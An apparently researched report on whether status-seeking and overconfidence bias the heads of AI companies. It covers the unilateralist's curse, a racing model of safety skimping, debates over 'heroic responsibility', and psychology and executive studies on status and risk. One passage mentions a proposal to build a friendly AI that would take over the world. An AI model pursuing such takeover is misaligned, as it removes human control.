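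One example is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have done it, but in 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, went ahead, reportedly saying that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Rabbits became the country's most hated pest and destroyed large areas of farmland.

If *N* people each have a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, and they err independently, the chance that at least one of them launches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five people who are each wrong 20% of the time, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

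This result does not depend on vanity, but vanity makes it worse. If a wish for status raised each person's chance of error to 30%, the chance of a launch would rise to 83%. However, if all five relied on the same information and always made the same mistakes, the chance of a launch would be only 20%. AI leaders read much of the same research, so their errors are probably not fully independent.

The curse makes the status explanation harder to prove. Outsiders mostly study the people who went ahead, and those people will tend to be the optimists even if nobody was biased. So even if a study found that the heads of AI companies underestimate the danger, it would not show that ambition caused the mistake. This is another reason to compare founders with equally worried people who never started a lab.

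The curse also strengthens the replacement argument. If a leader faces four others, each with a 20% chance of launching by mistake, there is a 59% chance that at least one of them will launch, far above the 15% that Nora needed. All five may correctly judge the project to be harmful, yet each may expect another leader to launch by mistake and believe his own version would be the safest. All five will then try to build, although at most one of them can be right about being the safest.

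Bostrom and colleagues suggest borrowing a remedy from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the prize, so rational bidders lower their bids to compensate. Somebody about to act alone should likewise estimate the project's value given that everyone else has judged it a bad idea. The paper also suggests a vote. If the five people in the example needed a majority, at least three of them would have to be wrong at once, and the chance of a launch would fall from 67% to about 6%.

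Deciding who should vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to take the step only because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. A vote among the heads of AI companies would leave out every scientist who had refused to start an AI company.

The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, citing Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It argues that anyone who defies the majority already has to overcome loyalty, punishment and pressure to conform. Bostrom and colleagues had conceded that mavericks seem to have brought about much of what people now regard as progress. But they suggested that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that a tendency to act too often could have been useful in the past because it offset an even stronger tendency to obey. Some of the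 essay's readers thought that modern technology changes the balance because one person's mistake can now do irreversible harm, whereas a mistake by Schindler or Tubman could not have ended the world.

Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project is worth the same whoever undertakes it, while the replacement argument depends on the opposite assumption. A founder who can show that his laboratory is much safer than the others has a partial answer to the unilateralist's curse, but he still has to explain why equally well-informed people turned down the same opportunity.

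### Racing and the wish to beat a rival

Competition can also change how much risk each developer takes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

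A team can therefore win by skimping on safety. If a team with a capability of 0.9 takes full precautions, it scores −0.1, while a weaker team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.2. The weaker team wins, with a 60% chance of disaster.

How much teams skimp on safety depends on their *enmity*, *e*. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that enmity could be above 1, meaning a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, but they leave that case out of the model.

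In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it. But it also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, the team chooses full safety. When *µ* is 1, the chance of disaster is:

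| Number of teams | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

Halving the enmity has the same effect on safety here as halving the number of teams. Lower enmity never increases the danger in any version of the model, but extra teams usually do, which counts against founding another laboratory. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a larger field is then more likely to contain a winner skilled enough not to skimp on safety. The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) supports the general worry about extra teams, finding that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

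Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when both teams know both capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found instead that secrecy makes restraint harder. The results differ because Armstrong's teams decide only once, so learning that a rival is close only gives them a reason to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can keep responding to each other, and a firm that can hide its progress can build up a lead before the other reacts.

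Enmity covers any reason for disliking a rival's success. Some reasons are respectable, such as the fear that the rival would misuse AI, which Musk suggested when he called Larry Page cavalier about it. Lost profits and status-seeking also raise enmity. Rank is relative, so a rival's triumph lowers a leader's standing even if it benefits everybody. A leader with hero-motivation would lose the chance to make the rescue, as Jacinta would have if Abdullah had reached the child first. All these motives have the same effect on safety in the model, so we cannot infer from a company's recklessness which of them caused it.

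One leader's grudge can make another leader careless. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the stronger team takes just enough risk that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting safety further to overtake it. A runner-up who hates to lose will take more risk to win, so the stronger team's safety level falls as the runner-up's enmity rises. That safety level equals the stronger team's lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the enmity is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

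In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers in a simplified race. The players repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps that also paid more right away. Each unsafe move raised the player's own chance of a setback if he won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90%.

Neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han registered in advance was supported. Players did not behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose the unsafe move after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe moves, but this result was less robust, since race position had a clear effect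 in one statistical model and not in another. The study gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's risk-taking. It provides little evidence about external risk or status, because the players themselves bore the risk and those who fell behind could lose money as well as pride.

### Heroic responsibility

*Heroic responsibility* is AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for taking responsibility for an outcome, whatever one's assigned role. For example, a lifeguard who reports a frayed rescue rope to his manager has done his job, but under heroic responsibility he isn't finished until somebody replaces the rope.

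Wei Dai has argued that heroic responsibility, or a similar idea that did not come from Yudkowsky, helps to explain why several laboratories are racing to build superhuman AI without the public's consent. Each believes, or says, that it is justified because it is trying to save the world. The idea might be sound if people could easily overcome their biases, but he thinks the drive for status and power is too deep-seated. Societies therefore use boards, informed consent and the separation of powers to limit the damage that biased people can do. Someone who feels personally answerable for the outcome has a reason to override these safeguards when they get in the way. Wei Dai's example was the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman. If Altman believed that the board was obstructing his mission, heroic responsibility would seem to justify, or even require, fighting back. Wei Dai offered no evidence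 that Altman saw it that way.

One commenter replied that the heads of AI laboratories probably don't believe in heroic responsibility, and that any who do have misunderstood it. Yudkowsky has written at length that people must keep to moral rules even when the stakes are high. On this reading, heroic responsibility obliges people to succeed without breaking those rules or engaging in motivated reasoning, and starting a laboratory to join a doomed race is close to the opposite. The commenter also saw nothing heroic in a founder resisting dismissal, since founders in any industry would do that.

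Wei Dai gave a good answer to the charge of misunderstanding when he pointed out that Yudkowsky himself once proposed building a friendly AI that would take over the world and make it safe. If the man who named the idea misapplied it, its defenders should explain what went wrong and how later followers could avoid the same mistake.

Another participant distinguished taking responsibility from seeking power and compared several AI leaders on that basis, relying on personal impressions and giving no evidence. Wei Dai asked how anyone could tell the difference, and whether it would matter in the end if power corrupts most people whatever their intentions. The participant did not believe that power corrupts most people, and listed some signs that distinguish the two groups. The participant said that people who take responsibility stay with a problem long after others give up, turn down money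 and prestige that don't interest them, and remain recognisably loyal to their earlier selves, while people who seek power change causes readily, follow fashion and try to collect credit.

A third suggestion was to keep heroic responsibility but add a rule against doing things that some notable group would consider very harmful. Wei Dai thought this was too untested to replace boards and norms that already do some good. His critic doubted that those boards and norms make much difference to AI. Someone else made a version of the replacement argument, objecting that bad people will ignore the warning, so good people gain nothing by heeding it.

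To make his case, Wei Dai would need to show that leaders who see themselves as saving the world override boards and break promises more often than equally ambitious leaders who don't. The heads of software or oil companies would make a useful comparison, since they also fight to keep their jobs. It would also help if a leader had written, at the time of a decision, that the mission justified ignoring a rule he would otherwise have kept.

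Defenders of heroic responsibility would need examples of people who believed in it, had a great deal to gain by breaking a rule, and kept the rule because of that belief. Otherwise they can say that any believer who behaves badly never understood the idea, and then no evidence could count against it. Similarly, anyone who wants to distinguish responsibility from the pursuit of power would have to rate leaders by the proposed signs before a crisis, then check whether the ratings predicted who gave up power during the crisis.

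## Experiments on status, self-persuasion and moral self-image

Psychologists can randomly vary an ordinary person's audience, role or incentives and measure the effect, which nobody can do with the head of an AI company. In some experiments, people know the odds and choose how much risk to take. These bear on Ruth, who launched although she knew the danger. In others, people have to estimate something, as Martin did, and a motive may shift their estimate.

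### Gambling in front of equals

Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2008), in *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men*, asked whether men gamble more when other men of the same standing are judging them. Their first experiment used 94 students, 42 of them men, at Franklin & Marshall College in the United States. Each student sat in front of a video camera, believing that students of the same sex at another college would watch the recording and evaluate his or her choices. Some expected judges from Princeton, which students rated above their own college. Others expected judges from Swarthmore, which they rated about equal, or Gettysburg, which they rated lower. (The camera was off, and there were no judges.)

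The students imagined they had put $60 into a company that then went bankrupt. They could recover $20 for certain or accept a one-in-three chance of recovering all $60. Either choice is worth $20 on average. A second experiment, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, repeated the problem with judges supposedly from Harvard, UC San Diego or a local city college.

| Judges' status compared with the student's | Men who gambled, first experiment | Men who gambled, second experiment |
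|---|---|---|
| Higher | 43% | 24% |
| Equal | 79% | 64% |
| Lower | 29% | 33% |

Ermer and colleagues explain the pattern by analogy with animal contests. An animal gains little by fighting a much stronger or much weaker rival, because both already know who would win, so serious fights are between near equals. A man who has just lost money in front of his equals may expect a challenge and take risks to head it off. Consistent with this explanation, the judges' status made no difference when the men imagined sharing in a company's profits and had lost nothing, and a follow-up with 74 men found the same.

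If this is right, a founder is most likely to gamble just after losing status in front of his peers, which is one way to read Musk's launch of xAI. He would not feel that urge in front of his own junior staff.

The evidence is thin, though. The percentages in the first experiment are consistent with 11 of 14 men gambling in front of equals and 6 of 14 in front of superiors. If one of the 11 had played safe, the difference would not have been statistically significant. In the second experiment, Ermer and colleagues counted only the 64 men who saw the bankruptcy problem among the first three of six problems, after noticing that the effect was weaker in men who saw it later. There was also no group without judges, so it is unclear whether judges of equal status make men bolder or judges of unequal status make them more cautious.

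The women's results show how easily groups of this size produce a false pattern. In the second experiment, 10% of women gambled in front of equals and about half did in front of anyone else, an effect as large as the men's but in the opposite direction. None of the theories being tested predicted this, and the effect vanished when Ermer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 78 more women. They reasonably attributed it to noise. They reported no similar retest of the men's result.

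Another finding matters more for AI than any of these, which is that the judges' status had no significant effect on men or women in medical problems, where the risk fell on other people. In one problem, the same students chose between two treatments for 60 people with a fatal disease. One treatment would certainly let 40 die, and the other had a two-thirds chance of letting everyone die and a one-third chance of saving everyone. Status had no significant effect even in a later version where the patients were the student's friends, or in a problem about drugs that might extend other people's lives. Taken at face value, the research suggests that a man might risk his own money to keep his rank, but not other people's lives.

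### Dominance and other people's losses

Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan's *Perilous and Unaccountable* examines *moral hazard*, in which a person stands to gain from a risk while others bear most of the potential harm. Across 13 studies, Brady and colleagues compared the two routes to high rank, dominance and prestige.

In one study, 210 American finance professionals first rated themselves on statements measuring dominance, such as "I enjoy having control over others", and prestige, such as "Members of my peer group respect and admire me". They then made five investment decisions for a client. In one, a safe option would earn the client $3,000 and the professional a $450 commission. The alternative was a gamble with an even chance of earning the client $4,500 and the professional $1,130, or earning both nothing. Choosing the gamble would lower the client's average return from $3,000 to $2,250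 and raise the professional's average commission from $450 to $565.

Each extra point of dominance on a seven-point scale was associated with roughly 50% higher odds of choosing the gamble. Prestige had no significant relationship with the choice.

To find out whether dominance causes such choices, Brady and colleagues randomly assigned roles to 1,818 people recruited online. Everyone imagined being a managing director at a hedge fund who could put up to $1 million of a client's money into an investment that was equally likely to double or disappear. One group received a description of themselves as a dominant leader, another as an admired and respected one, and a third received no description. The manager earned a 20% commission if the investment succeeded. If it failed, the manager lost nothing in the version given to half of the participants and paid a 20% penalty in the version given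 to the other half. The table gives the average amount they invested.

| Role | No penalty for the manager | Penalty for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | $537,650 | $337,000 |
| Admired | $436,190 | $311,500 |
| No description | $404,440 | $304,350 |

Without a penalty, people in the dominant role invested about $133,000 more than people given no description, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. With a penalty, the three groups did not differ significantly. So the dominant role led people to take more risk when it fell on the client, but not when they shared it. The penalty had a larger effect than the role, cutting the average investment by 25% to 37%, depending on the group. This fits the explanation based on money at least as well as the one based on status.

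In this experiment, people in the dominant group read that they were willing to use threats and intimidation, so their choices may show only how they think a domineering boss behaves, a problem that a large sample does not solve. Two other experiments strengthen this suspicion. Both used scenarios such as a finance chief deciding whether to take government aid that struggling restaurants need more. When 395 people read much the same description as the hedge fund managers, the dominant role raised their stated likelihood of taking such a risk by only 3 percentage points compared with the admired role, which could easily be chance. When 972 people read a more forceful version, in which it was "extremely important that you are individually successful", the difference was 18 points.

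The most useful of the 13 studies for this report assigned no roles and paid real bonuses. Its 544 participants believed they were investing for other participants, their clients. Each extra point of self-rated dominance went with about 35% higher odds of choosing a gamble that was bad for the client and good for the investor. Dominance made no difference to gambles that were neutral for both, or to choices that guaranteed a larger commission for the investor. A general taste for risk would have shown up in the neutral gambles, and greed in the choices with a guaranteed commission.

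Participants were not assigned their level of dominance in that study, so some other trait, such as narcissism, low empathy or a sense of power, could explain both the ratings and the choices. Brady and colleagues controlled for all three in two further studies, and dominance still predicted moral hazard. Eight of the studies were *preregistered*, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. This makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives a favourable result.

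Brady and colleagues acknowledge that they did not observe actual leaders. Their results also apply to only one of the two parts of status. Prestige had no consistent relationship with moral hazard in these studies, but a founder who sees himself as humanity's rescuer presumably wants admiration. The questionnaire also covers how people treat others rather than how much they want status, and people can frighten their colleagues without caring much what anyone thinks of them.

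### Believing one's own pitch

Unlike the gamblers in these experiments, who all knew the odds, an AI leader has to guess them, often while persuading other people. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested the theory that people become overconfident because it helps them convince others.

The 288 participants took a ten-minute intelligence test in Munich, and a computer ranked them in anonymous groups of four. Half of them then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, face to face, that they had done well. The rest heard nothing about this. Because the news came after the test, it could not have affected anyone's score. Afterwards, everyone privately stated the probability that they were in the top two of their group, and the payment rules rewarded honest answers.

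Half of all participants are in the top two by definition, so accurate estimates would average 50%. People who did not know about the persuasion stage put their own chances at 57.8% on average, compared with 62.0% for people who expected to persuade. The difference of 4.2 points, or 0.23 standard deviations, was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant without one unusually modest person in the comparison group. Schwardmann and van der Weele therefore repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a difference of 6.4 points. Together, the two experiments provide strong evidence of a difference.

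They also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Before the interviews, each persuader received a hint about his result that was right three times out of four, so some people became more or less confident by luck. For every percentage point that a hint added to a person's confidence, the interviewers' estimate of his chances rose by about a third of a point. The persuaders could say only one sentence, which stated their chance of being in the top two. The effect remained after controlling for the number they stated, so some of their confidence must have come across in their manner.

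Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found similar results in a separate experiment. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their own performance more, and the extra confidence made them more persuasive. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that brought them more good news. The team was not wholly independent of the theory, because it included von Hippel, one of the two researchers who proposed it. The biased search is useful to know about because a company's records may show which tests its leader asked for.

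Laboratory volunteers have little practice in persuasion, and experts might be harder to fool. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, where the organisers randomly assign each team a side and give it 15 minutes to prepare. The debaters argued about 19 motions, including one to regret the European Union's freedom of movement. Just before each debate, they estimated how likely certain factual statements were to be true and how likely their side was to win in the other rooms, and they could earn money for accurate answers.

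The debaters thought a statement was more likely to be true if it helped the side they had just been assigned, and they grew more confident that this side had the better case. Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect on how they divided money between charities was weak.

Carelessness does not easily explain the bias. It persisted when the reward for accuracy rose from €5 to €50, and after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side, even though they could then list more of their opponents' arguments. More experienced and successful debaters distorted the facts less than others but were just as overconfident about their side. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the bias to preparation, because people spend their time collecting arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for that.

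The effect was also much smaller, at about 21% of the average in earlier laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive topics, or that journals may have favoured large effects. Anyone applying laboratory figures to company founders should probably reduce those figures by a similar proportion.

### What a founder has to sell

A founder raising money is in much the same position as the debaters, except that he chose his side and will argue it for years. Telling investors that his systems are safe should lead him to underestimate the danger of AI, while raising money by warning about that danger should lead him to overestimate it, at least for systems built by other companies.

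The belief a leader is most at risk of holding too confidently is that his own laboratory is more careful than its rivals. This is a belief about rank, like the belief that one's test score is in the top two of four, and Nora's decision to build depended on it. If she has spent a year telling recruits that her company is more responsible than Viktor's, she is likely to be too sure of it. Viktor has been telling his own recruits the opposite, so he is likely to be too sure of his company as well.

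None of this shows that status in particular is the motive. The Munich volunteers wanted €15, and although debaters compete for standing among their peers, the experiment varied which side they argued, not how much they wanted to win. Self-persuasion would bias a founder who cared only about money as much as one who cared only about glory.

Cameron Anderson's research comes closer to separating the two. In *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence* (2012), Anderson, Brion and colleagues reported six studies. The first four examined how overconfidence wins status. The last two tested whether wanting status causes overconfidence, and found that people who wanted status more were more overconfident, including when the researchers had prompted the desire. Participants given the prompt rated themselves higher than others on skills that bring status in business.

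These studies provide the most direct experimental evidence that wanting status can change what a person believes. However, they relied on a brief prompt, and psychologists have had trouble replicating many results that rely on prompts. The studies also measured participants' beliefs about their own talents. A founder who overrates his talents may well underrate the danger of what he builds, but the studies did not test this.

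### Doing good as an excuse

The wish to be a hero might work differently, by making a questionable act feel permissible. *Self-Serving Altruism?* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) reported three experiments in which people could cheat for money. Participants cheated more when somebody else would share the gains, and more still as the number of beneficiaries rose. They also felt less guilty about it. The same effect might apply to a founder who believes that eight billion people will benefit.

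Gino and Ariely also co-wrote a 2012 paper on honesty, which the journal *PNAS* retracted in 2021 because one of its experiments contained fabricated data. Both deny fabricating it. The retraction did not concern the 2013 experiments, but it is a good reason to look for the same result elsewhere. Scott Wiltermuth had found it independently in *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split* (2011), where people cheated more if they shared the proceeds, even with an anonymous stranger.

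These experiments concern cheating, which the participants knew was against the rules. But launching a risky AI system usually breaks no rule, and the people who would benefit are also the people in danger. The narrower lesson for AI is that people find it easier to do something they want for themselves when it also benefits others.

*Moral licensing* is the proposed tendency to allow oneself worse conduct after acting well or feeling virtuous. In an early experiment by Monin and Miller (2001), people who had been given a chance to reject sexist statements were then more willing to say that a job suited a man better than a woman. Similarly, an AI leader who has founded a safety laboratory or pledged his fortune to charity might feel entitled to take a risk he would otherwise have refused.

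The evidence for moral licensing looked good for about a decade and then weakened. Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with more than 7,000 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. But unpublished studies showed smaller effects than published ones, which suggests that weaker results were less likely to be published. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected the same data for this bias and found an effect of 0.18 with one method and none with another. Blanken and colleagues had also tried three times to replicate a well-known experiment in which people became less generous after writing about their own good qualities, and had failed each time.

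A later, larger analysis by Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) suggests why the results vary so much. Across 111 experiments, the effect was substantial (about 0.6 standard deviations) when somebody had observed the participant's good deed and small (about 0.14) when nobody had. If being observed explains the difference, moral licensing depends mostly on reputation rather than self-image, which would make it a matter of status. A founder's public reputation for caring about safety could then make him more careless, while good deeds nobody saw would have little such effect. This is plausible, but experimenters have tested it on small acts of generosity and prejudice, not on dangerous technology.

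### Who gets the credit

Status can bias a leader only if other people grant it for the wrong things. Two sets of experiments looked at what people grant status for. One concerned people who warn of disasters, and the other concerned people who take risks for the common good.

*Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but very large risks because they expected blame if nothing happened. They thought others would see them as alarmist and as having wasted society's resources. The reluctance appeared among Americans, Chinese people, local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers. It was stronger when the person would be the only one to warn, and when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence.

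Extinction from AI was such a risk when Musk and Altman spoke about it in 2014 and 2015. If warning about it lowered their standing, a leader who cared only about standing would have had reason to keep quiet, so these findings are some evidence that they were sincere. The joint statement of 2023 is weaker evidence because each person signed alongside many others. Famous investors may also lose less standing from a false alarm than a junior scientist does, or a warning may benefit someone who is about to offer the remedy.

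The same reluctance could mislead a leader who has no bias of his own. Suppose an engineer privately thinks there is a 2% chance that the next system will do something catastrophic. She has no test result to show, and none of her colleagues has said anything. Caviola and colleagues found that people were least willing to speak under these conditions. If ten such engineers stay silent, the leader will conclude that nobody is worried and underestimate the danger. Caviola and colleagues propose a system that lets experts warn anonymously.

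People who act for the common good fare better than people who warn. *Do people still endorse prosocial others when they put them at risk?* reports five preregistered experiments with 3,700 American and British participants, who had real money at stake. In each, a decision-maker could raise overall welfare and reduce inequality, but doing so put the participant's money at risk. Participants supported such decision-makers less when they bore a risk themselves, and less still as the risk grew. Yet they preferred them to decision-makers who kept things as they were, even though that was better for the participants. Participants' impression of the decision-maker improved after a good act that exposed them to a medium risk.

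So people notice when somebody gambles with their money for a good cause, but they still admire him to some extent. This supports Wei Dai's premise that altruists earn status for trying, before anyone knows the result. Someone who acts boldly for everyone's benefit gains credit at once, while someone who warns of a danger expects to look foolish if it never comes. If the public treats AI the same way, ambitious people who care about the danger have a reason to build it as well as warn about it.

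However, the two sets of experiments did not compare warners with doers directly, so the size of any difference is unknown. The second set also dealt with financial risks. Participants were sensitive to how much they might lose, and a possible loss of life could easily turn their admiration into anger.

### From volunteers to founders

Most of these participants were students or online respondents, and they had a few dollars at stake. Larger stakes might make people think harder, but the debaters' tenfold bonus gives little reason to expect that this would be enough. AI leaders are also not rewarded for accuracy as these participants were. A founder loses his launch if he correctly judges that his system is too dangerous, but if he wrongly judges it safe, he may enjoy years of success before anyone finds out.

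Founders also differ from volunteers in how they got their positions. If confident people are more persuasive, investors will tend to fund overconfident founders, and the heads of companies will be overconfident even if pitching has never changed their minds. An outsider who finds that founders are too optimistic therefore cannot tell whether the job made them so. Experiments with debaters avoid this problem through random assignment, but founders of AI companies are not randomly assigned to their role.

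The bias could grow or shrink over time. The debaters had held their view for 15 minutes, whereas Altman has been arguing for OpenAI since 2015. Ten years of repetition might strengthen a founder's belief, but customers, failed products or hostile questions might correct it. The debates lasted an hour and left the bias about the same, so they provide no evidence of how it would change over a decade.

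Besides their use of volunteers, the studies described here have another limitation. None of them randomly varied a threat to someone's status and then measured how dangerous that person thought their own project was for other people. The gambling experiments stated the odds, so they could not show whether status changes an estimate of danger. The belief experiments asked about test scores, talents and the strength of an argument, none of which can hurt a stranger.

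Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Volunteers could design a product, see the same safety data, estimate the chance that the product would lose strangers money, and decide whether to launch it. They would be rewarded for accurate estimates. Before estimating, half of them, chosen at random, would be told in public that a rival had overtaken them. Everyone would get the same prize for finishing, so those who fell behind would lose status but not money. If they gave lower estimates than the other volunteers for their own product but not for their rival's, the loss of status would have changed their judgement of the risk to others. If their estimates were the same but they launched more often, the loss of status would have made them more willing to accept that risk, as in Ruth's case.

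## Studies of chief executives, founders and scientists in competition

Chief executives make decisions worth billions of dollars and leave records of them, so researchers can check whether the laboratory findings hold when the stakes are real. These studies lack random assignment, so the reliability of each one depends on how good its comparison group is.

### Executives who bet on themselves

Executives rarely tell researchers what they privately believe about their own abilities, so Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, looked for evidence in their personal finances. Large American companies often pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which let them buy company shares at a fixed price for a set period, usually ten years. If the fixed price is $10 and the shares rise to $20, an executive can buy at $10, sell at once and put the profit somewhere safer. A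 cautious executive will usually do this well before the option expires, because his job and much of his wealth already depend on the company.

Malmendier and Tate studied 394 large American firms from 1980 to 1994 and compared how often overconfident executives and other executives bought other companies. They classified executives as overconfident if, at least once, they kept a stock option until its final year even though the shares were at least 40% above the exercise price when that year began.

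The overconfident executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of their 662 years in charge, or 16%. The others did so in 343 of 3,249 years, or 11%, so the odds were 65% higher for the overconfident group. Investors also reacted worse to the overconfident group's bids. In the three days around a bid, the buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% relative to the market, compared with 0.12% for the other executives.

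The pattern also held within companies. Keith Crane, who ran Colgate-Palmolive for the first four years of the sample, never held a stock option until it expired and never made an acquisition. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some options until they expired and made four acquisitions in 11 years. Comparisons like this rule out the explanation that some companies make more acquisitions whoever runs them. But a board that wants to expand may look for a bold chief executive, and then the acquisitions would reflect the board's plans as well as the chief executive's character.

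Malmendier and Tate tested reasons other than overconfidence for holding on to an option. An executive with good inside information should have profited by waiting. On average, these executives would have done slightly better by cashing in a year earlier and buying the stock market index, though the difference could be chance. The link with acquisitions was clearest among those who lost by waiting. The executives who held their options also preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash. A taste for risk doesn't explain that preference, but overconfidence does, because someone who thinks the market undervalues his shares will not want to use them as payment.

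The study also helps to distinguish Ruth's fault from Martin's. An executive who buys companies to run a larger firm, knowing that the deals will lose money, has good reason to sell his own shares first. These executives kept their money in the company, so they probably believed in what they were doing, as Martin did. This is good evidence that people at the top of large firms can sincerely misjudge important decisions, at their own expense. It doesn't show why they do, since a wish for status, an optimistic temperament or a run of luck could each produce the misjudgement.

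AI founders' shareholdings are not a similar test of what they believe about catastrophe. A founder who keeps all his shares shows that he expects the company to prosper. Shareholders often don't pay for harm to outsiders, so he may expect this even if he thinks the company's products could do them great harm.

### What an award does to the winner and his rivals

An award from a business magazine raises a chief executive's standing on a particular date, so researchers can compare his conduct before and after. This is harder to do with his confidence, which may go back to childhood. In *Superstar CEOs*, Malmendier and Tate (2009) matched each award winner with a chief executive who had not won but had been about as likely to win, given his record and company.

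The winners' companies then did worse than the others, both in the stock market and in their operations. The winners received more pay, spent more time writing books and sitting on other companies' boards, and were more likely to use accounting choices to make profits look better. Companies whose shareholders had strong rights suffered no such decline, which suggests it was avoidable.

Magazines tend to honour people at their peak, after which most do worse. The matching should account for this, because the executives in the comparison group were having similarly good years. But Malmendier and Tate could match only on what the records contained, and the editors may have seen something the records left out. The results also don't show whether fame made the winners reckless. They might have become too cautious, for fear of losing their new reputation, or they might have been busy writing books.

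Having status is also different from wanting it. *Ripple Effects of CEO Awards* (Shi, Zhang and Hoskisson, 2017) comes closest to testing competition for status. It studied chief executives from the S&P 1,500, an index of American companies, who had not won an award but whose direct competitors had. The paper argued that an overlooked executive would want to restore his standing, and that a large acquisition is a quick way to get attention.

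The overlooked executives made more acquisitions after the award than before it, and the increase was larger among those who had had a good chance of winning. *Failing To Win Awards Can Drive CEOs To Risky Decisions*, an article from Rice Business, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the number of acquisitions rose by 8.2% more than at comparison companies that did not compete with a winner, and their value rose by 70.9% more. The main change therefore seems to have been in the size of the deals. Investors also reacted worse to these acquisitions than to the same executives' earlier ones.

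Shi and colleagues compared executives with their own earlier conduct, so a permanently bold character cannot explain the change. Someone else's award also brings an executive no new technology and takes no money from him directly. The status explanation for AI leaders would gain support from similar evidence, if a leader's judgement changed when a rival pulled ahead and everything else stayed the same.

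Chief executives who make big acquisitions after a rival wins an award may be responding to competitive pressure, even if their pride is hurt too. Magazines give awards to executives whose companies are doing well, so the award may simply come when the rival's company has become a more dangerous competitor. Overlooked executives might also fear for their jobs. *Getting a sunburn from reflected glory?*, a study of 857 American companies from 2006 to 2015, found that boards were more likely to dismiss a chief executive who had not won an award when a competitor's chief executive had.

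A later study makes it less likely that fear of dismissal is the whole explanation. Cho and Choi (2024), in *Star CEOs*, also found that companies took more risk after a competitor's chief executive won an award, and that the increase was larger at companies that had been doing well relative to their goals. The leaders of those companies presumably had the least reason to fear for their jobs but, like the near-winners in the earlier study, were close enough to the top to mind someone else winning.

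But *Competing with Superstars* reports that the rivals of award winners took more risk, innovated more and performed better, and that their shares rose. The gains were larger for rivals who had no award of their own, which fits a wish to catch up. They were also larger for executives whose boards could remove them fairly easily, so fear of dismissal may have contributed after all. The two sets of findings can both be true if envy leads executives to spend more on everything, including good research and bad acquisitions. Rivalry for status would then lead executives to take more risk without consistently making their decisions worse.

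The same test would be hard to run on AI leaders. When Hassabis shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in October 2024, the other heads of frontier labs were, in a sense, rivals who had been passed over, but there are only a handful of them, they were all speeding up already, and there was no comparable group of AI companies outside the race to serve as a control.

### Measuring vanity from a photograph

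Chief executives of public companies seldom agree to take personality tests, so in *It's All about Me* (2007), Chatterjee and Hambrick used public information to estimate narcissism in 111 heads of computer hardware and software companies. *Narcissism* in this research means an inflated view of oneself and a constant need to have it confirmed, a trait that everyone has to some degree. It is therefore closer to a wish for admiration than the dominance measured by questionnaires in the experiments on moral hazard.

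Chatterjee and Hambrick's *It's All About Me* measured chief executives' narcissism by the size of their photograph in the annual report, how often press releases named them, how often they said "I" or "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the company's second-highest-paid executive. An executive pictured alone on more than half a page received the top score for the photograph. Executives with high scores changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had big wins or big losses, but generally did no better or worse on average than companies whose executives had low scores.

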